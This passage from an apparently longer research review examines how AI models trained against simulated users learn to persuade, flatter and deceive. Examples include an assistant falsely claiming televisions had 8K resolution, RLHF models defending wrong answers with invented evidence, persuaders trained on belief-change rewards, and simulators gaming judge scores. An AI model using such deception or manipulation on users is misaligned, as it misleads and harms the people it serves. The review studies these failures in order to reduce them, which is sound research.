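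The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests. El and Zou treat the 925 choices as independent, which puts the result 3.8 standard errors from an even split. But about 19 people judged each pair, and a pitch that appeals to one person is likely to appeal to others. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of only 0.1, the result would be about 2.3 standard errors from an even split. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance.

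The test provides almost no evidence about whether the trained model's deception worked. GPT-4o had flagged 2.60% of this model's pitches as misrepresentation, so a typical set of 49 would contain one or two flagged pitches. Training had raised the rate by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.16 of the 6.2 points by which the trained model beat an even split. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from something else, such as clearer writing, livelier wording or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag.

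The experiment also covered only one model and one of the three settings. It left out campaign speeches and social media posts, where people may know enough to notice a false claim or may already distrust the source. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts.

In the sales setting, the simulated customers and the human participants plausibly shared a weakness, because neither saw the original product description and so couldn't check the model's claims against it. In one example, the trained Qwen or Llama model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the description didn't mention that material. A real buyer would find out what the case was made of when it arrived, but the model would already have been rewarded for the sale.

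### Persuaders trained on simulated targets

Other researchers train persuaders directly on changes in a simulated person's opinion. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters to argue for a claim against Qwen2.5-7B. After each exchange, the target rates its agreement with the claim and with the opposite claim, from 0 to 4. These ratings, s and s′, combine into a score from 0 to 1:

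S = 0.5 + (s − s′)/8.

The main reward is the change in S divided by the largest possible change in that direction. A rise from 0.25 to 0.5 gives a reward of 0.33, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 gives 0.5, so the same increase gives a larger reward when the target already partly agrees. Smaller terms penalize repetition, excessive length and bad formatting.

ToMAP adds two aids to ordinary reinforcement learning. The persuader first lists likely objections, and a small separate model estimates how strongly the target holds each one. Han and colleagues tested the persuaders on the training target and four others. The figures below are for the persuader built on Qwen2.5-3B, averaged over three collections of debate topics:

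| Simulated target | Change in agreement before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After ToMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (used in training) | 8.4 | 14.7 | 19.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 12.9 | 11.3 |
| Phi-4 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.5 | 7.7 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 |

The gains carried over to three of the four new targets. On Phi-4, ordinary reinforcement learning made the persuader worse than before training, and with ToMAP it ended up about where it started. A second persuader, built on a Llama model, improved on Phi-4 with both methods, so Phi-4 alone does not explain the drop. The Qwen persuader had apparently learned some habits that worked on its training target but made it less persuasive to Phi-4. It also repeated itself more often towards the end of ordinary training, despite the penalty.

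The target in these debates was always an AI, and its instructions described it as "a sensible AI agent" rather than asking it to imitate a person. Human experts read 100 finished conversations and correctly estimated the target's final opinion 78% of the time. This shows that the ratings mostly matched what the target had written, but it does not show that the same arguments would persuade a person.

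*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate reward. Its method, PROBE-RPO, trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to persuade a simulated person with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. In one scenario, a hospital administrator has to convince a senior doctor to give up a treatment protocol he helped develop.

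The reward has three parts:

- The final decision earns 3 points for acceptance, 1 for conditional acceptance, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection.
- A judge model's opinion of the persuader's strategy adds between −2 and 2 points.
- The change in the target's belief adds a smaller amount after each turn.

The researchers measure belief by asking a temporary copy of the target three yes-or-no questions, including whether it feels more open to the proposal than before. Each question's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". If B_t is the average score after turn t, the reward for that turn is (B_t − B_(t−1))/2, multiplied by a weight of 0.5.

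Full acceptance rose from 5.0% before training to 52.5% after it across 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% when the reward left out the change in belief. On a subset of 60 scenarios, the trained persuader won full acceptance from 51.7% of targets played by Qwen3-14B, the model used in training. When models not used in training played the targets, the rate was 75.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The trained persuader outperformed every untrained persuader in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which reached 38.3% when it also played the target.

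The persuader transferred well between models, but all three targets followed the same written procedure for deciding when to accept, reject or end the conversation. The persuader's instructions also described the possible decisions and recommended a strategy. It may therefore have partly learned to satisfy this procedure, which real people do not follow. Liu and colleagues did not test the persuader on people.

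Their experiments also show that a persuader can earn reward by making the target feel understood. Asking about the target's concerns raised the belief score more than any other tactic but had no significant effect on acceptance. Giving practical details of the plan increased acceptance the most and the belief score the least. When the researchers doubled the weight on belief, acceptance kept rising in training but fell from 25.0% to 17.5% on the new scenarios between steps 60 and 80. None of the three questions covered whether the target felt pressured, so a persuader could earn full reward while making a person uncomfortable.

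People who agree to something in conversation may not follow through. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) used records of real charity appeals in which some people agreed to donate and then gave nothing. A reward for agreement alone would score these empty promises as highly as donations. The paper's reward adds points for predicted agreement and donations but subtracts points for a predicted change of mind. With this penalty, fewer simulated donors went back on their word.

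### Targets with explicit rules for changing their minds

A persuader may rely less on one target's particular weaknesses if it faces targets who change their minds in different ways. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried this with criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. The persuader plays the prosecution. GPT-5-mini plays the court and is instructed to update its belief in the defendant's guilt according to a stated rule.

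One such rule, Grether's model, changes how much weight the court gives to new evidence and to its earlier opinion:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent. With α = β = 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. Suppose the court starts at 50% and hears evidence with a ratio of 3. A Bayesian court moves to 75%, a court that overreacts (β = 2) to 90%, and a court that underreacts (β = 0.5) to about 63%. Under other rules, the court moves back towards its initial opinion or favours evidence that forms a coherent story.

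The reward was the court's final belief in guilt minus its initial belief, whether or not the defendant was guilty. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models against either Bayesian courts alone or a mixture of courts, then tested them in 100 games with the mixture. The court's initial belief was 0.5, so the maximum gain was 0.5.

| Persuader | Before training | Trained on Bayesian courts | Trained on mixed courts |
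|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.286 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.348 | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.361 | 0.445 | 0.456 |

The researchers also ran a test closer to real decisions, using α and β values they had estimated from verdicts in 446 historical court sessions. Mixed training helped Llama (0.440 against 0.257) and Qwen (0.344 against 0.204) much more here, but Mistral did slightly worse with it (0.390 against 0.419). Because these tests varied the updating rule but kept the method of simulation, they do not show how the persuaders would do with a court played by an unrelated model.

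The persuaders may also have exploited GPT-5-mini's failure to follow Bayes' rule. The court eventually hears all the evidence, so the order should not affect a strictly Bayesian court's final belief. Yet the Mistral persuader trained on Bayesian courts made them completely certain of guilt in the test games, which strictly applying the rule would be unlikely to do in every case. In separate tests, Cheng and colleagues found that models told to follow Bayes' rule were still sensitive to the order of evidence.

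In the human part of the project, 35 people checked how strongly each piece of evidence supported the prosecution or defence, and nobody heard the trained prosecutors argue. The historical verdicts make the simulated courts more realistic in one respect, but it is unknown whether the prosecutors would persuade real people.

### Training on feedback from real people

The best evidence that training for approval can produce deception that works on people comes from experiments with human feedback. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the language model to score well with it. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers the model produced before and after this training were correct.

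Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. In the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people ran, and its code was harder to read.

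Unlike El and Zou's human test, this experiment separates persuasion from accuracy, because the researchers knew which answers were wrong. It shows that a policy can learn to exploit people's limited time and knowledge even when nobody intends it to. But the policy did not learn this from a simulated user that sent messages and ratings during a conversation. A policy trained that way would learn the same tactic only if the simulated user missed the same errors. A weaker model playing the user might miss more errors than people do, while a stronger one might catch errors that a hurried person would miss.

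A related problem occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it within days. The following month, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that user ratings could favour agreeable replies, and that the added reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

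In this case the ratings came from actual users, so simulator error cannot explain why they might favour agreement. The small group of users who tried the update before its release also seemed to like it, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. This fits a weakness shared by people and simulators better than one found only in simulators. The episode shows that agreeable behaviour can win people's approval, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unclear how much of that behaviour the thumbs-up signal caused.

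### Which tactics probably carry over

These results make it likely that some manipulation learned on simulated users would work on people. Training on a simulated audience made one model's pitches more persuasive to people, and training on human preferences made wrong answers more convincing. Neither experiment tested whether a deceptive tactic learned from a simulated user's rewards also succeeds with a person. The closest evidence may be the human study of hindsight feedback, in which people received advice from assistants trained with simulated feedback.

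The case that manipulation learned on simulated users also works on people is strongest for false claims that the user can't check at the time. Simulated and real users both lack the information to spot an invented product feature or a false booking confirmation, and Wen and colleagues found that people accept such claims when they have little time. The case is also fairly strong for flattery, because real users can reward it in their ratings. It is weaker for singling out gameable users. A policy learned to do this when they made up only 2% of its simulated population, but real users may not reveal their weaknesses as clearly.

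Persuaders that do well with several simulated targets have probably learned something more general than one model's quirks. We can't infer from this how much they would persuade people, since simulated people often change their opinions too much and may share errors. The persuaders in these experiments were small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might find tactics that work on more people, but it might also persuade them honestly more often.

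A direct test could be small. At the misrepresentation rate measured using GPT-4o, Llama's pitches for the 1,024 test products would contain about 27 cases. Researchers could ask people to choose between each misleading pitch and a version that differs only in the false claim, then reveal the true product description and ask whether they would still buy. The first choice would measure whether the deception worked, and the second would measure how many people it had led to buy something they otherwise would not have.

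## Making simulated users harder to exploit

Most methods for making simulated users harder to exploit are meant to make them behave more like people. If they succeed, a policy has fewer quirks to exploit that real users don't share. Other methods deliberately make the simulated user less forthcoming, or have it rate the assistant only after learning how the assistant's advice turned out.

### Learning from what users wrote

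Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8B on 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarized what the user wanted in each one, and UserLM-8B learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce an end marker where the real user had stopped writing. The summaries are deliberately vague because a simulator given every detail of its goal just repeats those details.

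Two of the tests suggest how a policy could exploit a role-played user. In one, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant claimed not to know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o offered an answer in about 61% of cases when it played the user, and UserLM-8B did so in about 6%. In the other, the assistant said it was unsure and suggested doing something else. GPT-4o stuck to its original question in 71% of cases and UserLM-8B in 95%. A policy trained with GPT-4o as the user could therefore earn reward by getting the user to answer its own question or by changing the subject.

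UserLM-8B's own weakness is that it invents demands. In coding and maths conversations, it added requirements that weren't in its goal, such as calling a function "rabbit", far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users do this too, but if fixed tests call the function by another name, an assistant that does what the simulated user asked loses reward.

A simulator can copy users' words without reacting for the same reasons. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer the user's stance, emotion and similar attitudes before writing the message. A judge model scores each attitude for consistency with what the real user wrote, and reinforcement learning raises these scores. How well this works depends on the setting. HumanLM-opinion's results differed greatly between coding and customer service.

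Wu and Khatua recount in *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* that the HumanLM team first spent about a month trying to do without real data. The team trained one simulator on 10,000 responses written by a language model and another on about 10,000 written by people. They used the same algorithm for both and rewarded similarity to the original response. The reward rose steadily on the synthetic responses but barely moved on the real ones, so a developer who saw only the synthetic result would have thought the simulator was learning to imitate users.

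This is probably because language models write alike. GPT-4o-mini's Reddit comments were about as predictable to an open Qwen model as that model's own, while people's comments were far more varied. Many people mocked the post they were replying to, whereas the language models agreed or disagreed with it for much the same reasons each time. The simulator may still have learned something from real data even though its reward stayed flat, since no simulator could closely match one person's unpredictable joke. But the flat reward does mean that progress on synthetic data is poor evidence of a better simulator.

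### Training against a detector

Another approach is to train the simulator until a detector can no longer tell it from a real user. Slingshot AI did this for its mental-health chatbot, Ash. The method that Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) describe in *DIAL* starts from a simulator fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions and repeats four steps:

1. The simulator holds conversations with a set of chatbots.
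2. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell these conversations from real ones.
3. At the user messages that most raised or lowered the discriminator's estimate, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The best and the worst of them form a pair.
4. The simulator trains to prefer the better message in each pair.

If p_t is the discriminator's probability, after user message t, that the session is real, the message scores

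r_t = log(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − log(p_(t−1) / (1 − p_(t−1))).

A message that raises the probability from 50% to 80% scores about 1.4, and one that lowers it from 80% to 50% scores −1.4. A pair counts only if the better message has a positive score and the worse one a negative score.

Zhu and colleagues ran three rounds and describe the discriminator's accuracy as falling from near-perfect to near-random. This description fits best at the start of a session. Two of the later discriminators were right only about 53% of the time after one user message, but 87% to 90% of the time by the 25th turn. The simulator's remaining oddities evidently show up over long conversations, which also give a policy the most time to find them.

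The simulators became more useful for testing. Zhu and colleagues had them talk to 14 chatbots and used GPT-5 to find problems in the chatbots' messages, such as dismissing the user's feelings. The correlation between problem rates with simulated users and with real users was 0.53 for the original fine-tuned simulator, 0.82 after two rounds and 0.78 after three. With 14 chatbots and one training run per simulator, some of that rise may be due to chance. Nobody has yet reported training a chatbot with a DIAL simulator, so its value for training is unknown.

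### Gaming the human-likeness score

A simulator trained to look human can exploit its score, just as a policy trained to please a user can, because the score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), simulators trained against a fixed discriminator reached the maximum score for naturalness within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The paper proposes retraining the discriminator at regular intervals on the simulator's latest conversations, so that the discriminator learns to recognize new exploits.

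Judge models can be exploited too. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, used a small Qwen model as the judge. Their simulators learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several possible replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training.

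DIAL limits how far the simulator can exploit one discriminator's errors, because the simulator trains on a fixed set of comparisons in each round before a new discriminator replaces the old one. The DIAL paper says this naturally prevents exploitation. That claim is too strong, and the paper itself lists as an assumption that the discriminator rewards realism rather than some exploitable artifact.

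Turing-RL puts a cap on the score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a judge model a real message and a simulated one, along with the user's earlier messages. The judge gives a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated message is), and the reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn a reward of 0.67. The researchers capped the reward because a simulator that seems more human than a real person is probably exploiting the judge, as happened in their early runs. But a score of 4, which means the judge can't tell the simulator from the real user, earns only 0.5, so the simulator still gets a higher reward for seeming slightly more human.

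The test with people gives some evidence that this happened. In it, 360 participants chose which of two messages the real user had written. They would choose a perfect imitation half the time.

| Simulator | Chosen over the real chat message | Chosen over the real Reddit comment |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 49% | 41% |
| Rewarded for matching the real message's content | 50% | 52% |
| Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

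Turing-RL closed a gap on Reddit, but on chat the fine-tuned simulator had no gap to close, and Turing-RL overshot. Perhaps it learned to write what people expect users to write, which differs slightly from what users actually write. Both results are also for single messages, so they are weak evidence of how a simulator behaves over a whole conversation or how well an assistant trained with it would serve people.

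### Reactions to an unfamiliar assistant

A simulator can match every stored conversation and still react wrongly to behaviour that those conversations don't contain, such as flattery, so matching past data is not enough for training.

Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with *ConvApparel*, a dataset of more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. Without knowing it, some got a helpful recommender and others a deliberately bad one, which misread their keywords and used a weakened search. Participants reported how satisfied and frustrated they had been at each turn. The researchers then gave simulators examples only from the helpful recommender and had them talk to the bad one. If a simulator has learned how people react, its simulated frustration should rise about as much as the participants' did.

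Meshi and Goldman (2026) summarize the results for three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. Each simulator held 300 conversations with each recommender. The role-played simulator stayed polite and patient with the bad recommender. The fine-tuned simulator and the one that looked up similar human conversations before each message expressed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as people had.

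Yet a trained detector identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial, including those of the fine-tuned simulator, from cues such as flawless grammar. A simulator can therefore look artificial and still react in roughly the right direction. For training, the reaction matters more, because a simulated user's endless patience with a bad recommender will change which reply earns the most reward, while flawless grammar rarely will.

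The limit on the sim-to-real gap in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* supports the same conclusion, because it depends on the simulator's errors in conversations with the trained policy. ConvApparel tests one large change of policy before any training, but that change makes the policy less competent, while training for approval usually makes a policy more charming. A recommender that praises the customer's taste and hides a poor fabric would be a more relevant test, but ConvApparel doesn't include one. Meshi and Goldman also say that nobody yet knows how faithful a simulator must be to train a good assistant.

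### Labels that leak the future

Developers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who gets frustrated. A common method is to have a language model read complete past conversations and give each one a label, such as "user ends up frustrated". The simulator then learns to write each user message given the label. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a simulator trained this way reacts wrongly to a new assistant, even if its underlying language model is perfect.

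However, the label depends partly on what the old assistant did. If users became frustrated because it gave useless answers, a simulator given the label "ends up frustrated" will write angry messages even to a new assistant whose answers are excellent.

In the paper's worked example, an assistant recommends one of two items. Customers buy item 1 80% of the time when it is recommended, and item 0 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of all past conversations ended in a purchase. The simulator learns from these conversations, each labelled "buys" or "leaves", and the developer tests a new assistant on equal numbers of simulated customers with each label. The new assistant always recommends item 1, so real customers would buy 80% of the time. But simulated customers labelled "buys" always buy and those labelled "leaves" always leave, so the simulated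 rate stays at 50%.

In training, the consequence would be worse than a wrong estimate. Both items would earn the same average reward, so even thousands of conversations would not teach the policy to prefer the one customers want. At most, it might learn random differences in the ratings.

The mismatch also grows with the length of the conversation. The proof uses the ratio of each user message's probability, given the label, under the new assistant to its probability under the old one. If the variance of this ratio is at least η at every turn, the variance over T turns is at least (1 + η)^T − 1. With η = 0.1, this lower bound is about 1.6 after 10 turns and 5.7 after 20.

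Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three ways to avoid the leak. A developer can give the simulator only facts settled before the conversation began, such as the user's initial request. The simulator can also update a description of the user's mood at every turn, using only what has happened so far. Or it can receive information about the assistant it is facing, though this information would have to be updated during training as the assistant's policy changes. Their tests on two sets of conversations support using these methods instead of labels based on the whole conversation.

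The developer can combine the first two by setting a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as low patience, and letting the assistant's behaviour decide what follows. This doesn't guarantee that the simulated user will become frustrated, which is appropriate because a good assistant may never frustrate one.

Simulators trained on summarized goals may have a mild form of the same problem. GPT-4o generated UserLM-8B's goals from whole conversations. If an assistant suggested adding a budget to a travel plan and the user agreed, the summary may include the budget as one of the user's original goals.

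### Users who hold something back

A more direct remedy for an overly forthcoming user is to make information conditional on what the assistant does. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask clarifying questions for a customer-service agent. Its reward is the rise in the probability it gives to the customer's true goal,

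log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation),

averaged over the words of the goal. Not asking earns 0. With a cooperative customer, this reward is easy to exploit, because even a generic question gets the whole goal in reply. The researchers therefore used a strict simulated customer, who gives information only in answer to a specific and relevant question.

On the tau-bench shop and airline cases, the trained model raised the agent's average success rate from 15.4% to 17.8%, or about four more successes in 165 cases. It stepped in 1.3 times per case, while the untrained model stepped in 4.2 times and did not help at all. The gain comes from the method as a whole, so it is weak evidence of how much the strict customer contributed.

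Being strict about facts works for simulated shop customers, but people seeking emotional support decide how much to reveal based on how the listener treats them. Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026) built this behavior into *CompanionBench*, a test for companion chatbots published in August. Each simulated user has a list of things to say, sorted by depth, and a hidden disclosure gate that controls which ones it can bring up.

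One simulated user is getting married next year and is terrified of it. On the surface, she explains sensibly how she chose her fiancé. Deeper down, she thinks the burdens of having children fall unfairly on women, and deepest of all, she fears losing control of her life. She shuts down when she is told that marriage is fine and she is overthinking it. If the chatbot says that this is a lot to carry, nothing changes. If it says that marriage must look like giving up her own say, she starts to talk about losing control. If it calls her sweetheart and tells her they will be so happy together, she answers "mm" and withdraws.

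The third reply sounds the warmest and does the most damage. A polite role-played user would probably have thanked the chatbot for it.

A follow-up in September gives the exact rules. The gate has five levels, from 0 to 4. Levels 0 and 1 allow only surface facts, levels 2 and 3 allow feelings, and level 4 allows the deepest material. As Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set out in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, each reply from the chatbot changes the level:

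| What the chatbot does | Effect on the level |
|---|---|
| Makes the user feel heard | Rises to 2 if it was lower |
| Makes the user feel safe | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Earns deep trust | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Gives a bland reply | Falls to 1 if it was higher |
| Rushes into advice | Stays the same, but the run of good replies starts again |
| Judges, lectures or says what shuts the user down | Falls by one, and the user becomes guarded |

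Even an unlocked item may stay unsaid. Otherwise the user would just be a slower source of information.

Training on real conversations alone didn't produce this behaviour. When the simulator was trained only on real conversations, the share of simulated users who went beyond surface facts was 8 percentage points higher with a good chatbot than with a bad one. When it was trained only on generated conversations that followed the gate, the difference was 61 points. Raters had judged the chatbot good in only 2.28% of the real conversations, so the data contained few examples of people opening up to a good one. This seriously limits imitation as a remedy, since the logs may lack the best behaviour a policy could learn.

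The gate reflects a designer's theory of how people open up, and real people follow it only in part. In 999 real sessions, people tended to reveal deeper things after the point where the gate would have opened. But their progress through the gate didn't reliably predict how much they revealed in the end. An apparent link between the two shrank to nearly zero when different judges made the two measurements.

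Both papers use the gate to test chatbots. If it were used in training, the policy could learn to exploit its fixed rules, for example by using a stock phrase that the simulator always accepts as a sign of understanding. The gate would therefore need the same comparison with real people as any other simulated user.

### Difficult and varied users

Some researchers search for difficult users automatically. The system that Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) present in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, called StressSim, rewrites the simulated user's tactics again and again to make an agent fail. The user may reveal things late or press the agent on unresolved points. To stop the user from winning by simply being impossible, each set of tactics is scored as

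−(share of subtasks the agent completed) − 5 × (1 if the conversation was invalid, otherwise 0).

A valid user must tell the agent everything it needs to know, keep the original goal, and stay natural, consistent and reasonably cooperative. Judge models check whether users meet these requirements. The search uses 20 conversations per task.

On the tau-bench shop cases, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 32% of tasks in all four attempts with an ordinary simulated user and 10% with the difficult one. The share of conversations that were valid on the first try rose from 96% to 100%. But hand-written difficult users were sometimes harder. On a set of booking tasks, a hand-written user who kept asking for unavailable services lowered the share of tasks completed in all four attempts to 16%, while StressSim lowered it only to 62%.

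Sharma and colleagues use these users for testing. Training on them would give a policy practice with problems that polite users never cause, but the worst valid customers are rare. A policy trained only on such customers might ask for confirmation at every step and annoy everyone else. The search for these customers is also specific to one agent and one task, so a developer would have to repeat it as the policy learned.

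Phan and colleagues trained policies on less cooperative users. They trained their simulator on customer-service cases to show 13 awkward behaviours, rewarding it for showing the right one at a suitable moment without contradicting the facts of the case. Their tests show the need for such users. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tau-bench tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general-purpose models played the user. With every simulator built specifically to play users, the agent's completion rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

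They then trained agents in eight environments, using either their own simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user. The agents trained with their simulator did better with all nine users that neither group had trained with. This is the best evidence that harder, more realistic users train better agents, and it goes further than the varied role-play that Suh and colleagues tried. Its weakness is that all nine users were simulators.

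Mixing several simulators is a cheaper way to get variety. Suppose every simulator rates an honest reply 0.6, while a flattering reply gets 0.8 from simulators that are swayed by it and 0.3 from those that aren't. If one simulator in three is swayed, the flattering reply averages 0.47 and training favours honesty. If two in three are, it averages 0.63 and training favours flattery. Using the lowest of the three ratings instead of the average would prevent this as long as one simulator rated the reply correctly, but a single overly harsh simulator could then give a good reply a low score.

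There is little evidence for mixing simulators. In the DIAL experiment, pooling four versions of the simulator gave a correlation of 0.80 with real problem rates, just below the best single version. Pooling would therefore help a developer who doesn't know which version is best. But the four versions were stages of one model, and even simulators from different companies tend to share errors. A single simulator can also provide variety, as in *LOGIGEN*, where a higher temperature made the simulated customer less predictable.

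### Rating the assistant after the outcome

Unlike the remedies described so far, which change how the user behaves, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) changes what the user knows when giving the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given at the end of a conversation is a prediction, because the user is guessing how the advice will turn out, and that the assistant can influence this guess. Simulating the outcome before asking for the rating removes much of the assistant's benefit from raising false hopes.

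In the online marketplace, a simulated customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the shop's three options has it. Only the assistant can see the full list of features. The customer talks to the assistant and then chooses option A, B, C or nothing.

Under ordinary training, the simulated customer rates the service before learning whether the purchase meets the requirement. An assistant trained this way falsely told the customer that televisions A and C both had 8K resolution. Under RLHS, the customer learns whether the purchase meets the requirement before rating the service, so they discover such a lie before they give the rating. The assistant trained on these ratings truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

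The researchers measure how the customer actually fared with a score they call true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying something that fails the requirement scores −1.
- Buying something that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

A customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable set costs $800 scores 0.8. In simulation, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered true utility until it was negative. Training on ratings given with hindsight raised both.

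Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants, both versions of Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited through Prolific. One was trained on simulated immediate ratings and the other on simulated hindsight ratings. Each participant received a requirement, asked the assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

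| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

An assistant trained on a simulated customer's immediate ratings also misled real customers. They liked it as much as the other assistant until they found out what they had bought, so their immediate ratings did not reveal that it had misled them. This is unusually direct evidence that simulated and real customers share a weakness.

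The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the assistants' answers were written in advance, so each group of 100 people reacted to a small set of replies. Participants didn't spend their own money. The trial also left out the untrained model, so it compares two kinds of training but doesn't measure how much deception the first kind added. Still, a difference of 0.59 in true utility is large, and it is consistent with the simulation results.

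The benefit also extended slightly beyond shopping. On a general test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the one trained on immediate ratings.

Hindsight feedback is only as reliable as the simulated outcome it is based on. In the marketplace, the outcome can be looked up in a table. The result of quitting a job or changing a medicine is harder to predict because it takes months to appear and has many causes. The assistant's claims can't influence the prediction, which Liang and colleagues argue limits the harm a faulty one can do, but the assistant can still steer users toward choices whose results the predictor overrates.

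In the advice setting that Williams and colleagues built, the outcome was always good, and the policy learned to leave out the dangers. Feedback given after an unrealistically good outcome is no better than feedback given before the outcome is known, and may be worse, because the user now seems to have evidence that the advice was good.

### What realism leaves in place

A perfect simulator would close the sim-to-real gap, but some of its simulated users would enjoy flattery, believe false booking confirmations and give a chatbot high ratings for approving of a relapse, because some people do. A policy trained on those ratings would learn manipulation that worked on real users as soon as it was deployed, whereas tricks learned from a cruder simulator might fail on them.

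Training on real messages, as UserLM does, or against a detector, as DIAL and Turing-RL do, does not protect against weaknesses that simulated users share with real people. It may make those weaknesses easier to find, since a policy gains little from learning which people are vulnerable when its role-played user thanks everybody. Zhu and colleagues warn that realistic simulators could help someone train a system to increase engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing, or to manipulate vulnerable people. HumanLM's modelling of emotion carries the same risk, because an accurate model of a user's feelings includes those an agent can exploit.

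A simulated shopper who fell for the same false compliment as a real one would score perfectly on ConvApparel's test. Removing leaked labels has the same limitation, because it makes the user's reactions accurate, including the gullible ones. Disclosure gates do somewhat better because they stop rewarding empty warmth, and an assistant that has to listen before it learns anything is probably a better companion. But if the reward is how much the user reveals, training also gives the policy practice at drawing secrets out of lonely people.

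Simulated users who hold on to their goals can help prevent one kind of manipulation, in which the agent talks users out of what they want. The booking assistant that talked a customer out of a film festival pass would get no reward for it if the simulated customer still wanted the pass. Real customers do get talked out of things, so this simulated customer is less realistic than a suggestible one, but it is safer to train on, and developers may sometimes want simulated users who are harder to fool than people are. Training with a mix of simulators also helps if at least some of them resist the manipulation, but not if they all share the same weakness.

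Hindsight is the only remedy here that directly removes the reward for a successful lie. It works even with gullible users, provided that the outcome exposes the lie and the user minds. It does much less about political flattery, which may never have a visible consequence. It also wouldn't catch an assistant that had changed what the user wanted, since someone who has come to depend on a chatbot over months may still rate it highly in hindsight.

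Shared weaknesses therefore require a score that doesn't come only from how the user feels. In shopping, true utility is such a score. In therapy, the score would have to measure how the patient fared, which is much harder to simulate. Williams and colleagues tried to supply an outside standard with judge filters and added safety data, but they still selected among the remaining replies by the user's approval. Realistic gullible users are valuable for testing with such a score, because a developer can run a finished policy on them and count how many it harmed, regardless of how much they liked it.
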